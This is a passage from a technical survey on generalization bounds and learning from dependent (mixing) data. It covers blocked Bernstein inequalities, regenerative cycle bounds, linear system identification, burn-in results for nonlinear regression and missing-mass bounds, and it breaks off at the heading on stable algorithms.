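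Experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning, stores a stretch of observations in a buffer and trains on random draws from it. A buffer of $B$ consecutive inputs covers about $sB$ distinct directions, so $B$ updates can reduce the error in all of them. This gives an average reduction of order $s/d$ per step. Replay improves the dependence on the mixing time from $t_{\text{mix}}$ to $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}$ in both the start-up error and the noise term, up to logarithmic factors.

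The theorem requires $s \le 0.21$, $B \ge s^{-7}$ and a dimension of at least order $B^4$. Even at $s = 0.21$, the buffer must hold more than 55,000 observations and the dimension must be at least of order $10^{19}$. The evidence for ordinary problems is a simulation with $d = 10$, $s = 0.01$ and buffers of 10,000. The error, averaged over 100 runs, began to fall at about $d\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}$ observations with replay and $d\,t_{\text{mix}}$ without it.

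### Bernstein's inequality on blocks

Recall that Hoeffding's inequality loses a factor of $a$ on blocks, which Bernstein's inequality can avoid. To compare the two, suppose that the $n/a$ blocks are exactly independent and that losses lie between 0 and $M$, so that the Hoeffding margin is $M\sqrt{a\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. Let $v_a$ be the variance of the sum of losses in one block, divided by $a$. In the form that Ziemann and colleagues use, Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

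$$R - \hat R_n \le 2\sqrt{\frac{v_a \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4Ma\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} .$$

If the observations are independent, $v_a$ is the variance of a single loss for every block length. The leading term is then the same as without blocks, and $a$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks like $1/n$. The table gives both margins for 100,000 independent fair-coin losses at δ = 0.05.

| Block length a | Hoeffding | Bernstein, variance term | Bernstein, total |
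|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0122 | 0.0055 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.0387 | 0.0055 | 0.0095 |
| 1,000 | 0.1224 | 0.0055 | 0.0454 |

The variance term is the larger one as long as $\ln(1/\delta)$ is below $\frac94\, n v_a/(Ma)^2$. (The corresponding condition in Ziemann and colleagues has $a$ where the calculation gives $a^2$, which makes the favourable range look wider than it is.)

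For dependent data, $v_a$ approaches the long-run variance as the blocks get longer:

$$\sigma_\infty^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(Z_0)\big) + 2\sum_{k=1}^\infty \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(Z_0), f(Z_k)\big) .$$

Let $\sigma^2$ now denote the variance of a single loss. The effective sample size from the first section is then $n\sigma^2/\sigma_\infty^2$, so the leading term of the blocked inequality adapts to the actual dependence. For example, if each draw appears $m$ times, the variance of a long average gives $\sigma_\infty^2 = m\sigma^2$. The leading term cannot use a smaller variance in general, because $\sigma_\infty^2$ is also the variance in the central limit theorem.

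### Why a whole class brings the loss back

This advantage can disappear when the inequality has to hold for every predictor in a class. Consider least-squares regression with $M = 1$, and let $D$ be the logarithm of the number of functions in a suitable cover. Fast rates come from looking only at predictors within some distance $r$ of the best one, where distance is the root mean square difference. For these, the relevant variance is of order $r^2$. Suppose for the moment that the data are independent and we use blocks anyway. A union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with about $D$, so the fitted predictor satisfies, up to constants,

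$$r^2 \le r\sqrt{\frac Dn} + \frac{aD}{n} .$$

The first term alone would give $r^2$ of order $D/n$. At that distance the second term is $a$ times as large as the first, so the inequality only gives $r^2$ of order $aD/n$, the rate for $n/a$ observations. Without blocks, $a = 1$ and the two terms have the same order. With $D = 10$, $n$ = 100,000 and $a = 100$, the bound on $r^2$ rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.01.

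The second term does not shrink with $r$ because two predictors can be close on average and still differ greatly at a few inputs. A block that repeats such an input $a$ times has a very large sum, and the union bound must account for such blocks. Ziemann and colleagues remove the extra factor for the square loss by assuming that functions with a small mean square cannot be very large at any input. For slower rates of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, the second term is negligible once $n$ is much larger than $a^2D$.

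### Bernstein inequalities for mixing sequences

Several inequalities apply to a dependent average directly and have no separate mixing term, so they set no floor on δ. Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions*, assume that α(k) ≤ $e^{-2ck}$, which covers geometric β-mixing up to constants. For one predictor and some $C > 0$ that depends only on $c$, they prove

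$$\Pr\big( |\hat R_n - R| \ge \varepsilon \big) \le \exp\Big( \frac{-C n\varepsilon^2}{M^2 + M\varepsilon\,(\ln n)(\ln\ln n)} \Big) .$$

A second version replaces $M^2$ with $v^2 + M^2/n$, but its logarithmic factor is larger, at $(\ln n)^2$. For a stationary process, $v^2$ is at most the variance of one loss plus twice the sum of its absolute covariances with all earlier and later losses. At $n$ = 100,000, the logarithmic factor is 28 in the first version and 133 in the second. The second version is better when nonzero losses are rare, since a loss that equals 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise has a variance of only about 0.01. Neither inequality gives a numerical value for $C$, so they establish rates but can't be used to certify the error of a particular predictor.

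The proof improves on blocks of equal length by removing gaps from the sample in a pattern like a Cantor set, keeping at least half of the sample at each stage. Some correction to the independent-data inequality is unavoidable, because the usual estimates for very large deviations can fail even for φ-mixing sequences with exponential rates.

For geometrically ergodic Markov chains, *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (Adamczak, 2008) proves a bound with only one factor of $\ln n$ and the long-run variance itself. Positive and negative covariances cannot cancel in $v^2$, because it adds their absolute values. For the two-state chain with λ = −0.9, which switches state at 95% of steps, the loss variance plus twice the sum of the absolute covariances is 19σ², but the long-run variance is σ²/19.

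*A Bernstein type inequality and moderate deviations for weakly dependent sequences* (2009), a companion paper by the same three authors, treats slower mixing. It allows α(k) to decay like $\exp(-ck^{\gamma})$ with γ < 1 and covers unbounded variables with sufficiently light tails. For bounded losses and large enough deviations, the tail probability is at most the sum of a Gaussian-type term in $n\varepsilon^2$ and a term of order $n\exp(-(n\varepsilon)^\gamma/C)$. The theorem also holds under τ-mixing, so it applies to the coin-driven autoregression, which is not α-mixing.

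Under φ-mixing, the logarithm disappears. *Fast rates in learning with dependent observations* (2012) quotes an inequality that Paul-Marie Samson proved in 2000. Let $K = 1 + \sum_k \sqrt{\varphi(k)}$. For a function with values between $-M$ and $M$ and variance σ², it implies

$$\Pr\big( R - \hat R_n \ge \varepsilon \big) \le \exp\Big( \frac{-n\varepsilon^2}{32K\sigma^2} \Big) \qquad \text{for } \varepsilon \le \frac{16\sigma^2}{MK} .$$

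For the two-state chain with λ = 0.9, $K$ is about 14, so the exponent is about 12 times smaller than the central limit theorem suggests. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) gives a similar bound but omits the 1 from $K$. For independent data, that version would imply that an average never deviates from its mean.

The same work includes a bound for C-mixing data with explicit constants. C-mixing is a condition based on smooth functions that also covers some deterministic systems. When the coefficients decay like $e^{-bk^\gamma}$, the bound replaces $n$ with $n/(\ln n)^{2/\gamma}$. But it holds only for $n \ge e^{3/b}$, which is about $10^{13}$ when $b = 0.1$.

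φ-mixing has a further advantage for fast rates, which require the variance of a sum to shrink in proportion to the variance of a single term. According to *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems* (2015), geometric φ-mixing ensures this, but the standard covariance bound for α-mixing requires a moment of order slightly above 2. The resulting learning rate is slower by a factor $n^\xi$, where ξ > 0 can be as small as we like.

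Samson also bounded convex functions of the whole sample, such as the largest average over a class of linear functions. *Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure* states this result for observations between 0 and 1. The result bounds fluctuations around the mean using the norm of a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $\sqrt{\bar\eta_{ij}}$ above it, where $\bar\eta_{ij}$ is the total variation measure from the first section. For the two-state chain with λ = 0.9, the squared norm approaches 380 in long samples, so $n$ observations count as about $n/380$ independent ones, compared with $n/19$ in the correlation-based calculation for the constant predictor.

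### Using observed cycles instead of mixing coefficients

We must know how fast the process mixes to use any of these inequalities. Banerjee and Alquier's inequality instead uses the observed cycle lengths of a regenerative process. A Markov chain regenerates whenever it returns to a fixed state that it visits with positive probability, but a regenerative process need not be Markov. One of their examples is the length of a queue in which each customer takes two time steps to serve. The queue length is not Markov because it does not include the remaining service time, but the process regenerates whenever the queue is empty.

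Choose a cutoff length $u \le n$ in advance. Let $L$ be the total length of the cycles completed by time $n$, $H$ the sum of the squared lengths of those no longer than $u$, and $T$ the total length of the others. Let $N$ be the number of completed cycles plus one, and $b(u)$ the expected cycle length when we count only cycles longer than $u$ and treat the rest as 0. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss over completed cycles differs from the risk by at most

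$$\frac{3\sqrt{H\ln(J/\delta)} + 2u\,\big(\ln(J/\delta)+1\big)}{L} + \frac{N\,b(u) + T}{L}, \qquad J = 2\big(1 + \lceil \log_2(n/u) \rceil\big) .$$

We can observe everything except $b(u)$ if we can see where the cycles begin. For the two-state chain with λ = 0.9 and $n$ = 100,000, we can start a new cycle at each visit to one of the states. The bound is then about 0.13 at δ = 0.05 and $u = 200$. The blocked Hoeffding bound was 0.063 for errors in one direction, but it required the value of β(a).

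The bound is loose partly because $H$ allows for the largest possible error throughout each cycle instead of measuring the variance of the loss. For independent fair-coin labels, with a cycle starting at every 1, $H/n$ is about 3, while the variance of a label is 1/4.

If the probability of a cycle longer than $t$ falls exponentially in $t$, a cutoff proportional to $\ln n$ reduces $b(u)$ to order $(\ln n)/n$, and ignoring it barely changes the bound. If the probability falls only like $t^{-\kappa}$, the expected error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ for κ > 2, but the bound gives $n^{-(\kappa-1)/\kappa}$ when κ is between 1 and 2. In that range $b(u)$ can contribute as much as the observable terms, so leaving it out could make the bound misleadingly small.

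The empirical average can converge at the slower rate. Suppose each cycle repeats one random label. The longest of the roughly $n/m$ cycles then has length of order $n^{1/\kappa}$, so its label has weight of order $n^{1/\kappa - 1}$ in the average. Labels $k$ steps apart belong to the same cycle with probability of order $k^{-(\kappa-1)}$, which corresponds to algebraic mixing with $r = \kappa - 1$. The error exponent is then $r/(r+1)$, the limit of Yu's rate for VC classes. If the cycle boundaries are visible and the labels do not depend on the cycle lengths, counting each label once restores the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

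## Cases where slow mixing costs little

Slow mixing makes the average of a series hard to estimate, but it can make the rule behind the series easier to learn. When a disturbance fades slowly, it shows up in many later values, and all of them help to reveal how the system passes disturbances on. Simchowitz and colleagues proved this for linear systems of the form

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + \eta_t ,$$

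where the state $X_t$ has $d$ coordinates and starts at 0, and the $\eta_t$ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $\sigma^2 I$. The learner observes a single run and chooses the matrix $\hat A$ that minimizes the sum of $\|X_{t+1} - \hat A X_t\|^2$.

### A single coefficient

In one dimension, $A$ is a number θ, and the least-squares estimate satisfies

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{\sum_t X_t \eta_t}{\sum_t X_t^2} .$$

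If |θ| < 1, the variance of the state approaches $\sigma^2/(1-\theta^2)$, so the denominator is about $n\sigma^2/(1-\theta^2)$. Each $\eta_t$ is independent of everything up to time $t$, which makes the terms of the numerator uncorrelated. The numerator's variance is therefore σ² times the expected denominator, and the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta^2}{n}} .$$

The table gives values for $n$ = 10,000, using the approximation β(k) ≈ $\theta^k/\pi$ from the section on mixing coefficients.

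| θ | Steps until β(k) < 0.001 | Effective sample size for the mean | Typical error of the estimate | Variance of the state | Excess prediction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | σ² | 0.0001σ² |
| 0.9 | 55 | 526 | 0.0044 | 5.3σ² | 0.0001σ² |
| 0.99 | 574 | 50 | 0.0014 | 50.3σ² | 0.0001σ² |

When θ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, mixing becomes about ten times slower and the error in the estimate of θ becomes about √10 times smaller. Predictions do not improve, because a one-step forecast multiplies that error by the current state, which is larger when θ is close to 1. The two effects cancel, so the excess risk is σ²/n for every θ in the table.

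At θ = 1 the process is a random walk, which never mixes, yet the estimate is better still. Up to constants, with probability about 1 − δ, the error is

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \approx \begin{cases} \sqrt{(1-|\theta|)\ln(1/\delta)/n} & \text{if } |\theta| \le 1 - c\ln(1/\delta)/n, \\ \ln(1/\delta)/n & \text{if } 1 - c\ln(1/\delta)/n < |\theta| \le 1 + 1/n, \\ |\theta|^{-n} & \text{if } |\theta| > 1 + 1/n . \end{cases}$$

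In the last case the state grows exponentially and soon dwarfs the noise. At θ = 1.01 and $n$ = 1,000, $|\theta|^{-n}$ is already 0.00005. (The published formula has an extra factor ln(1/δ) in the last line, for a fixed δ. This understates how the error depends on δ. For large $n$ the error is proportional to a ratio of two independent Gaussian variables, so halving a small δ roughly doubles the margin.)

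### The bound through the Gramian

In several dimensions, the relevant quantity is the controllability Gramian,

$$\Gamma_a = \sum_{s=0}^{a-1} A^s (A^s)^\top .$$

The covariance of the state after $a$ steps from 0 is $\sigma^2\Gamma_a$. Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_a)$ therefore gives the variance, relative to the noise, in the direction that the noise excites least. If no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

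$$\|\hat A - A\| \le C \sqrt{\frac{d\ln(d/\delta) + \ln\det(\Gamma_n \Gamma_a^{-1})}{n\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_a)}} ,$$

where the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. The block length $a$ can take any value for which $n/a$ is at least a constant times the numerator under the root. A longer block can only increase $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_a)$, so the best choice is usually the longest one allowed. The noise variance cancels because louder noise also produces larger states.

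If $A$ is a rotation scaled by ρ, the bound is of order $\sqrt{(1-|\rho|)\,d\ln(d/\delta)/n}$ until |ρ| is within about $d/n$ of 1, ignoring logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do better on all such systems by more than logarithmic factors. But the least excited direction can limit the gain. For example, if $A$ = diag(0.99, 0), the first coordinate has a variance of about 50σ², but the second is pure noise, so $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_a) = 1$ and the slow coordinate doesn't improve the bound.

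### Why the proof does not need mixing

The proof has to show that the states are large enough in every direction, and it uses blocks to do so without treating them as independent. Given a direction $w$ and the state at the start of a block, the component of the state along $w$ after $t$ further steps is Gaussian. Its mean depends on the starting state, and its variance depends only on the noise since then. A Gaussian variable is at least one standard deviation from 0 with probability at least 0.3, whatever its mean. So every block probably contributes a substantial amount to $\sum_t \langle w, X_t\rangle^2$, regardless of what happened before it. Simchowitz and colleagues call this property the block martingale small-ball condition.

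When mixing is slow, the mean depends on the starting state for a long time. This dependence can make the sum much larger than expected, but the proof only needs a lower bound on the sum.

The proof bounds the noise term $\sum_t X_t\eta_t$ relative to $\sqrt{\sum_t X_t^2}$ from the same run. Their ratio stays of order σ, up to logarithmic factors, even when the states are very large. Bounding the two sums separately would produce a bound that gets worse as mixing slows, because the effect of large states would no longer cancel.

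The constants are too large for the bound to give useful guarantees in practice. The general theorem behind it has a leading factor of 600 for such systems. At θ = 0.9, the theorem requires roughly 90 million observations to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, though the typical error at 10,000 observations is 0.0044. A separate analysis of the scalar case gives better constants. The argument also requires a correct linear model, a fully observed state and noise that cannot be predicted from the past.

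### Nonlinear regression after a burn-in

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend the idea to nonlinear regression. They assume that

$$Y_t = f_0(X_t) + W_t ,$$

where the class contains $f_0$ and the noise $W_t$ has mean 0 given the current input and everything before it. Such noise is called martingale difference noise. Setting $Y_t = X_{t+1}$ covers the task of learning how a system evolves.

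Let $\hat f$ be the least-squares predictor and $\hat g = \hat f - f_0$ its error. Since $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as $f_0$, expanding the squares gives

$$\frac1n \sum_t \hat g(X_t)^2 \le \frac2n \sum_t W_t\, \hat g(X_t) .$$

Doubling both sides and moving one copy of the left-hand sum to the right gives

$$\frac1n \sum_t \hat g(X_t)^2 \le G_n, \qquad G_n = \sup_g \frac1n \sum_t \big( 4W_t\, g(X_t) - g(X_t)^2 \big) ,$$

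where $g$ ranges over the differences $f - f_0$. The negative term penalizes large $g$ and keeps the supremum finite. For linear functions in one dimension, $G_n$ is $4/n$ times the square of the ratio from the previous proof. For sub-Gaussian noise, the bounds on $G_n$ that Ziemann and Tu use are the same as for independent inputs and do not depend on the mixing time.

This controls the error on the training inputs, but we want the error on fresh inputs. It is enough to show that the sample average of $g(X_t)^2$ is not much smaller than its expectation. If the average is larger than the expectation, a bound on the average also bounds the expectation. A lower bound on the average is easier to prove than an upper bound, because a few huge values can push an average of squares far above its expectation, but it falls far below only if most of the values that contribute to the expectation are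 missing from the sample.

### Hypercontractivity

Some functions still escape this control. For instance, $g$ might be 0 except on a rare set of inputs, and a sample that misses this set says nothing about $g$. Ziemann and Tu limit such functions with a hypercontractivity condition. In the stationary case it requires

$$\mathbb E[g(X)^4] \le C\, \big( \mathbb E[g(X)^2] \big)^{\kappa}$$

for every difference $g$, with an exponent κ between 1 and 2. With κ = 1 the condition says almost nothing, because every function bounded by $B$ satisfies it with $C = B^2$. With κ = 2 it rules out narrow spikes. The indicator of a set with probability $p$ has second and fourth moments both equal to $p$, so it needs $C \ge 1/p$. Linear functions of a centred Gaussian input satisfy the condition with κ = 2 and $C = 3$.

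On a finite set of states, every function $g$ satisfies the condition with κ = 2 and $C = 1/\pi_{\min}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state. This is because $g^2$ is at most $\mathbb E[g^2]/\pi_{\min}$, so the fourth moment $\mathbb E[g^4]$ is at most $(\mathbb E[g^2])^2/\pi_{\min}$.

To measure dependence, Ziemann and Tu use the squared norm of Samson's matrix from the previous section, written Δ here. Suppose that all differences are at most $B$ in absolute value, and let $N_r$ be the size of a cover of those whose root mean square is $r$. Then, for every $r$,

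$$\mathbb E\big[ (\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2 \big] \le 8\,\mathbb E[G_n] + r^2 + B^2 N_r \exp\Big( \frac{-n\, r^{4-2\kappa}}{8C\Delta} \Big) .$$

(The class of differences must also contain every scaled-down copy of its members, but we can enlarge the class to include them.) Dependence appears only in the last term, which bounds the error added when some function looks much smaller on the sample than it really is.

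With κ = 2, the power of $r$ disappears. Once $n$ is large compared with $C\Delta \ln N_r$, the last term is negligible and the i.i.d. rate in $G_n$ remains. The sample size needed for this is the burn-in. With κ = 1, the exponent is proportional to $nr^2/\Delta$, so $r^2$ must be at least of order $\Delta \ln N_r / n$, and dependence affects the leading term again. Values of κ strictly between 1 and 2 also allow the i.i.d. rate, but require a longer burn-in or faster mixing.

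Geometric φ-mixing keeps Δ bounded as $n$ grows, but slower decay can also be enough. If φ(k) falls like $k^{-r}$ with $r$ between 1 and 2, Δ grows like $n^{2-r}$, which is slower than $n$. Finite-dimensional classes with κ = 2 therefore need $r > 1$. Ziemann and Tu state that Δ grows like $n^{1-r}$ for $r$ between 0 and 1, but this overlooks the square roots in the matrix, which make Δ grow faster than $n$ in this range. Larger classes need faster decay. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like the inverse of the cover's radius, $r$ must exceed 4/3.

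### How long is the burn-in?

The earlier chain that spends 1% of its time in a rare state has $C$ = 100 and Δ ≈ 79,000. For a single function, the theorem guarantees a failure probability below 5% only after nearly 190 million steps. A direct calculation suggests that about 200,000 steps are enough for the sample to contain at least half the expected share of the rare state. This chain needs a long burn-in, but the figure from the proof is about a thousand times too large.

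A process that mixes fast can still need a long burn-in. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) considers binary sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last $m$ symbols. Learning the whole table of probabilities requires seeing every possible window of length $m$. Even for independent tosses with a 60% chance of 1, a window of 20 symbols is all zeros with probability only $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 91 million. The paper puts the practical limit for checking the full table at a memory of about 16 to 20 symbols.

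Ziemann and Tu derive a burn-in for stable linear systems in which the powers of $A$ decay like $\rho^k$. The sample size they show to be sufficient grows like $d^2/(1-\rho)^4$, up to logarithms and noise-dependent factors. Raising $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies this sample size by about 10,000, while the mixing time grows only tenfold. The theorem does not cover systems with $\rho = 1$, which Simchowitz and colleagues can handle.

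Gaussian noise needs an extra step, because the Gaussian autoregression has φ(k) = 1 at every gap k. Ziemann and Tu replace any noise vector beyond a large radius with 0. This almost never changes the data, and it keeps the state bounded, which limits how extreme the worst past in Δ can be.

### A simulation

Ziemann and Tu tested the prediction on a nonlinear system with 25 coordinates. At each step the system multiplies the state by a random symmetric matrix, halves the negative coordinates, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.01. Twelve eigenvalues of the matrix equal ρ and the other thirteen equal ρ/3, with ρ set to 0.9 or 0.99.

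They compared learning from one run with learning from independent inputs. For the independent data, they generated a new run for every time $t$ and kept only the state at time $t$. Each input therefore had the same distribution as in the single run, and any difference in performance had to come from dependence. They repeated the comparison on 20 data sets and estimated the excess risk from 1,000 new runs.

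The ratio of the two excess risks approached 1 as the sample grew, and did so more slowly at ρ = 0.99, as the theory predicts. But the theorem's burn-in is far longer than this system needs. It grows like $d^4/(1-\rho)^6$, with a further factor of 16 for the halving, which gives about $6 \times 10^{12}$ observations at ρ = 0.9, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### When the class misses the true function

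Everything so far assumes that the past cannot predict the noise. Ziemann and colleagues drop this assumption for stationary β-mixing data and keep the square loss. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor in the class, and call $W_t = Y_t - f^*(X_t)$ the noise, although it may now depend on the input and on earlier noise. The class must be convex or contain the true conditional mean. (Outside these cases, least squares can be slow even with independent data, and a modified estimator can avoid the problem.)

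The comparison of $\hat f$ with $f^*$ on the sample gives the same inequality as before. If the class is convex, moving from $f^*$ towards another member cannot reduce the risk, so $\mathbb E[W g(X)] \le 0$ for every difference $g = f - f^*$. Subtracting this expectation can only make the right-hand side larger:

$$\frac1n \sum_t \hat g(X_t)^2 \le \frac2n \sum_t \big( W_t\, \hat g(X_t) - \mathbb E[W g(X)]\big|_{g=\hat g} \big) .$$

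The proof then bounds two random quantities over the whole class. The quadratic process compares the left-hand side with its expectation, and again only one direction matters. The multiplier process, which determines the final rate, is the sum on the right.

For the multiplier process they apply the blocked Bernstein inequality. To avoid the factor of the block length that a whole class can bring back, they assume that the class is weakly sub-Gaussian. For bounded functions this means

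$$\max_x |g(x)| \le L\, \big( \mathbb E[g(X)^2] \big)^{\eta/2}$$

for some η between 0 and 1. Functions on an interval with slope at most 1 are an example. If such a function reaches height $h$, it must stay near that height over a width of about $h$, so its mean square is at least of order $h^3$ when the inputs are spread evenly. This gives η = 2/3. A version for unbounded functions restricts how fast their moments grow.

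Combined with generic chaining, this condition gives an error bound without a factor for the block length in its leading term. For a class whose cover at radius $u$ has about $(1/u)^D$ members, the mean squared distance between $\hat f$ and $f^*$ is, after a burn-in, at most a constant times

$$V \cdot \frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad V = \sup_g \mathrm{Var}\Big( \frac{1}{\sqrt a} \sum_{t=1}^a \frac{W_t\, g(X_t)}{\|g\|} \Big) ,$$

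where $\|g\|$ is the root mean square of $g$ and the supremum covers functions close to $f^*$. (For unbounded data, a moment slightly above the second replaces the variance.)

### Where the dependence went

This bound is consistent with the agnostic lower bound of the previous section, which makes a loss proportional to the mixing time unavoidable. The two are compatible because $V$ is the variance of a sum over a whole block and includes the covariances between different times.

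In the example behind the lower bound, with inputs of ±1 and a target that is always 1, the best weight for the chain that switches with probability 0.01 is 0, so $W_t = 1$ at every step. The normalized product $W_t\,g(X_t)/\|g\|$ is then $X_t$ itself, up to sign, and for long blocks

$$V \approx \frac{1 + 0.98}{1 - 0.98} = 99 .$$

At $n$ = 10,000 this gives an excess risk of 0.0099, the value found earlier. If the linear model is correct and the noise is independent with variance σ², the products are uncorrelated and $V = \sigma^2$, regardless of the mixing time.

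Intermediate cases depend on the inputs and the noise together. Suppose the noise is independent of the inputs but has correlation $\theta^k$ at lag $k$, while the inputs have correlation $\lambda^k$. The products then have correlation $(\lambda\theta)^k$, and

$$V \approx \sigma^2\, \frac{1+\lambda\theta}{1-\lambda\theta} .$$

With λ = θ = 0.98, this is about 50σ². It is σ² if either the inputs or the noise is uncorrelated over time. So the loss remains even with a correct model when both the inputs and the noise are persistent.

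The burn-in can still be large. In the Bernstein bound at distance $r$ from $f^*$, the range term is $a r^\eta$ times the variance term, up to constants. With $\eta = 1$ and $r^2$ of order $D/n$, the range term becomes negligible once $n$ is large compared with $a^2D$. For linear regression with 10 independent ±1 inputs at each time, fair-coin noise and blocks of 100, the sufficient sample size at $\delta = 0.05$ is about 7 million, not counting an unspecified constant.

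For smooth functions of many inputs, η can be small. With one bounded derivative and 20 inputs, η is 1/11, so at $a$ = 100 the range term is negligible only when $r$ is far below $10^{-22}$. Ziemann and colleagues acknowledge that the burn-in can grow exponentially with the dimension unless the number of derivatives grows in proportion to the dimension.

Similar results hold when several regression tasks share a representation, a common set of features that the learner also has to find. In *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024), φ-mixing again affects only the burn-in. Under geometric mixing at a fixed speed, the burn-in grows by a logarithmic factor.

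### An additive mixing time

Maurer's bound depends on whether the training points lie close to everything the process is likely to produce. It uses neither the square loss nor a model of the noise. Ziemann and colleagues note that it is more general than their own bound but does not seem to give sharp rates for the problems they study.

Suppose every loss function in the class is $L$-Lipschitz. If a new observation lies within distance $s/L$ of some training point, its loss exceeds the largest training loss by at most $s$. Therefore, for all functions at once, the probability that the loss exceeds the largest training loss by more than $s$ is at most the missing mass, which is the probability that a new observation lies farther than $s/L$ from every training point.

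We can estimate the missing mass from the fraction of observations that lay farther than $s/L$ from all earlier ones. For independent data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is at most twice this fraction plus $e\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)$. At $n$ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.008. For φ-mixing data, the estimate compares each observation only with those at least τ steps earlier, where τ is long enough for dependence to fade. This leaves $n - \tau$ comparisons, so the sample size falls to $n - \tau$ instead of $n/\tau$.

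The gain can be large for a noisy cycle, a process that steps through 100 states in order but jumps to a random state with probability 0.0001 at each step. φ takes about $\tau$ = 46,000 steps to fall to 0.01, yet the first 100 observations almost always include every state because jumps are rare. For the class of all two-valued functions on the states, a typical blocked bound in the realizable case is of order $\tau \ln(2^{100})/n$, or about 32 at $n$ = 100,000. The missing-mass bound is of order $100/(n-\tau)$, or about 0.002, before accounting for constants and the remaining dependence of about 0.01.

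The relevant property here is recurrence, or how soon the process returns to each region. By Kac's theorem, an ergodic process that starts in a set of probability $p$ takes $1/p$ steps on average to return to it, however slowly it mixes. But some returns can take much longer than average. For example, the process that repeats its last value with probability 0.99 reaches new regions a hundred times more slowly than independent draws would. In such cases the missing mass shrinks more slowly and the mixing time reappears as a factor, as it does in Maurer's worst-case bound on the missing mass.

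The method also needs data of low intrinsic dimension, because the number of cells needed to cover the data grows quickly with dimension. With cells of side 0.1, covering a unit square takes 100 cells, while a ten-dimensional unit cube takes 10 billion. Images of one rigid object under rotation can meet this requirement even though they have many pixels, because a few angles determine each image. The predictor must also fit nearly every training point well, because the guarantee is based on the largest training loss. The proof can exclude a few exceptional points, but the method gives no useful guarantee for a noisy problem with an average loss of 0.2 if individual losses often equal 1.

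### Longer memories and many runs

*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (Yüksel, Even and Flammarion, 2024) studies linear systems in which the next state depends on the last $m$ states through $m$ separate matrices. Stacking these $m$ states into a single vector gives a system with a memory of one step. But with 5 coordinates per state and 20 lags, the stacked system's matrix has 10,000 entries, of which only 500 are unknown.

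Working with the lags directly, Yüksel and colleagues consider $N$ independent runs of length $T$ and bound the sum of the squared errors in all entries by a quantity of order

$$\frac{m d^2}{N(T-m)} ,$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the matrices. The numerator is the number of unknown entries, so the memory length does not reduce the effective sample size beyond the first $m$ steps of each run. The estimator needs a bound on the size of the matrices in advance. If each matrix has rank at most $r$, then $rd$ replaces $d^2$, but nobody knows how to compute the corresponding estimator efficiently in general.

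For strictly stable systems, they also find that fitting fewer than $m$ lags can reduce the amount of data required, though the fitted coefficients may be biased. For a scalar process with lag coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, the least-squares estimate of the first coefficient converges to 0.5/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71, when only one lag is fitted.

With many independent runs, no single run has to mix. Suppose we have 1,000 runs of 500 steps each, with a mixing time of 100 steps. Treating each run as one observation gives a sample size of 1,000, and dividing the total number of steps by the mixing time gives 5,000. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the effective sample size is the full 500,000 steps, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers maximum-likelihood estimation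 when the model is correct, not only the square loss.

The proof first treats whole runs as independent observations and bounds how far the fitted distribution of a run is from the true one, measured in Hellinger distance. The squared distance shrinks like the number of parameters divided by the number of runs. Near the true parameter, the squared distance is approximately quadratic in the parameter error, with the Fisher information of a whole run as its coefficient. If this information grows in proportion to the length of a run, the squared parameter error shrinks in inverse proportion to that length.

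That growth is an assumption about the parameter of interest, and it can fail. If each run only repeats the result of a single coin toss, a longer run contains no further information about the coin's bias, so the effective sample size is the number of runs. If the first toss instead selects one of two coins with different known biases, and the run consists of fresh tosses of the selected coin, the accuracy with which we can estimate how often each coin is selected still depends on the number of runs. If the biases are also unknown, longer runs help to estimate them.

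### Excess risk and risk

None of these results gives the uniform bound for arbitrary bounded losses that the blocked Rademacher bound provides. The regression results depend on the square loss or a likelihood. Their proofs use the term $g(X_t)^2$, which grows with the distance from the best predictor and offsets the noise, but the 0–1 loss has no such term in general. A uniform bound must also hold for each predictor in the class. The central limit theorem already gives an error of order $\sqrt{\sigma_\infty^2/n}$ for the constant predictor on the switching label, so no argument can remove the dependence.

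The regression results also bound only the excess risk, which is the fitted predictor's risk minus that of the best predictor, and not the size of either risk. For example, the earlier process fixes a magnitude of 1 or 2 once and then chooses only the signs at random. Its values are martingale difference noise around 0, so a constant fitted by least squares has an expected excess risk of $2.5/n$, exactly as for independent data with the same variance. At $n$ = 10,000 this is 0.00025, yet the empirical risk is still about 1.5 away from the true risk.

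## Bounds for particular algorithms

A bound over a whole class must hold for its worst predictor, even if the learning algorithm would never return it. If changing any single observation barely changes an algorithm's output, the algorithm cannot fit noise closely, so a guarantee for its output need not depend on the size of the class.

### Stable algorithms

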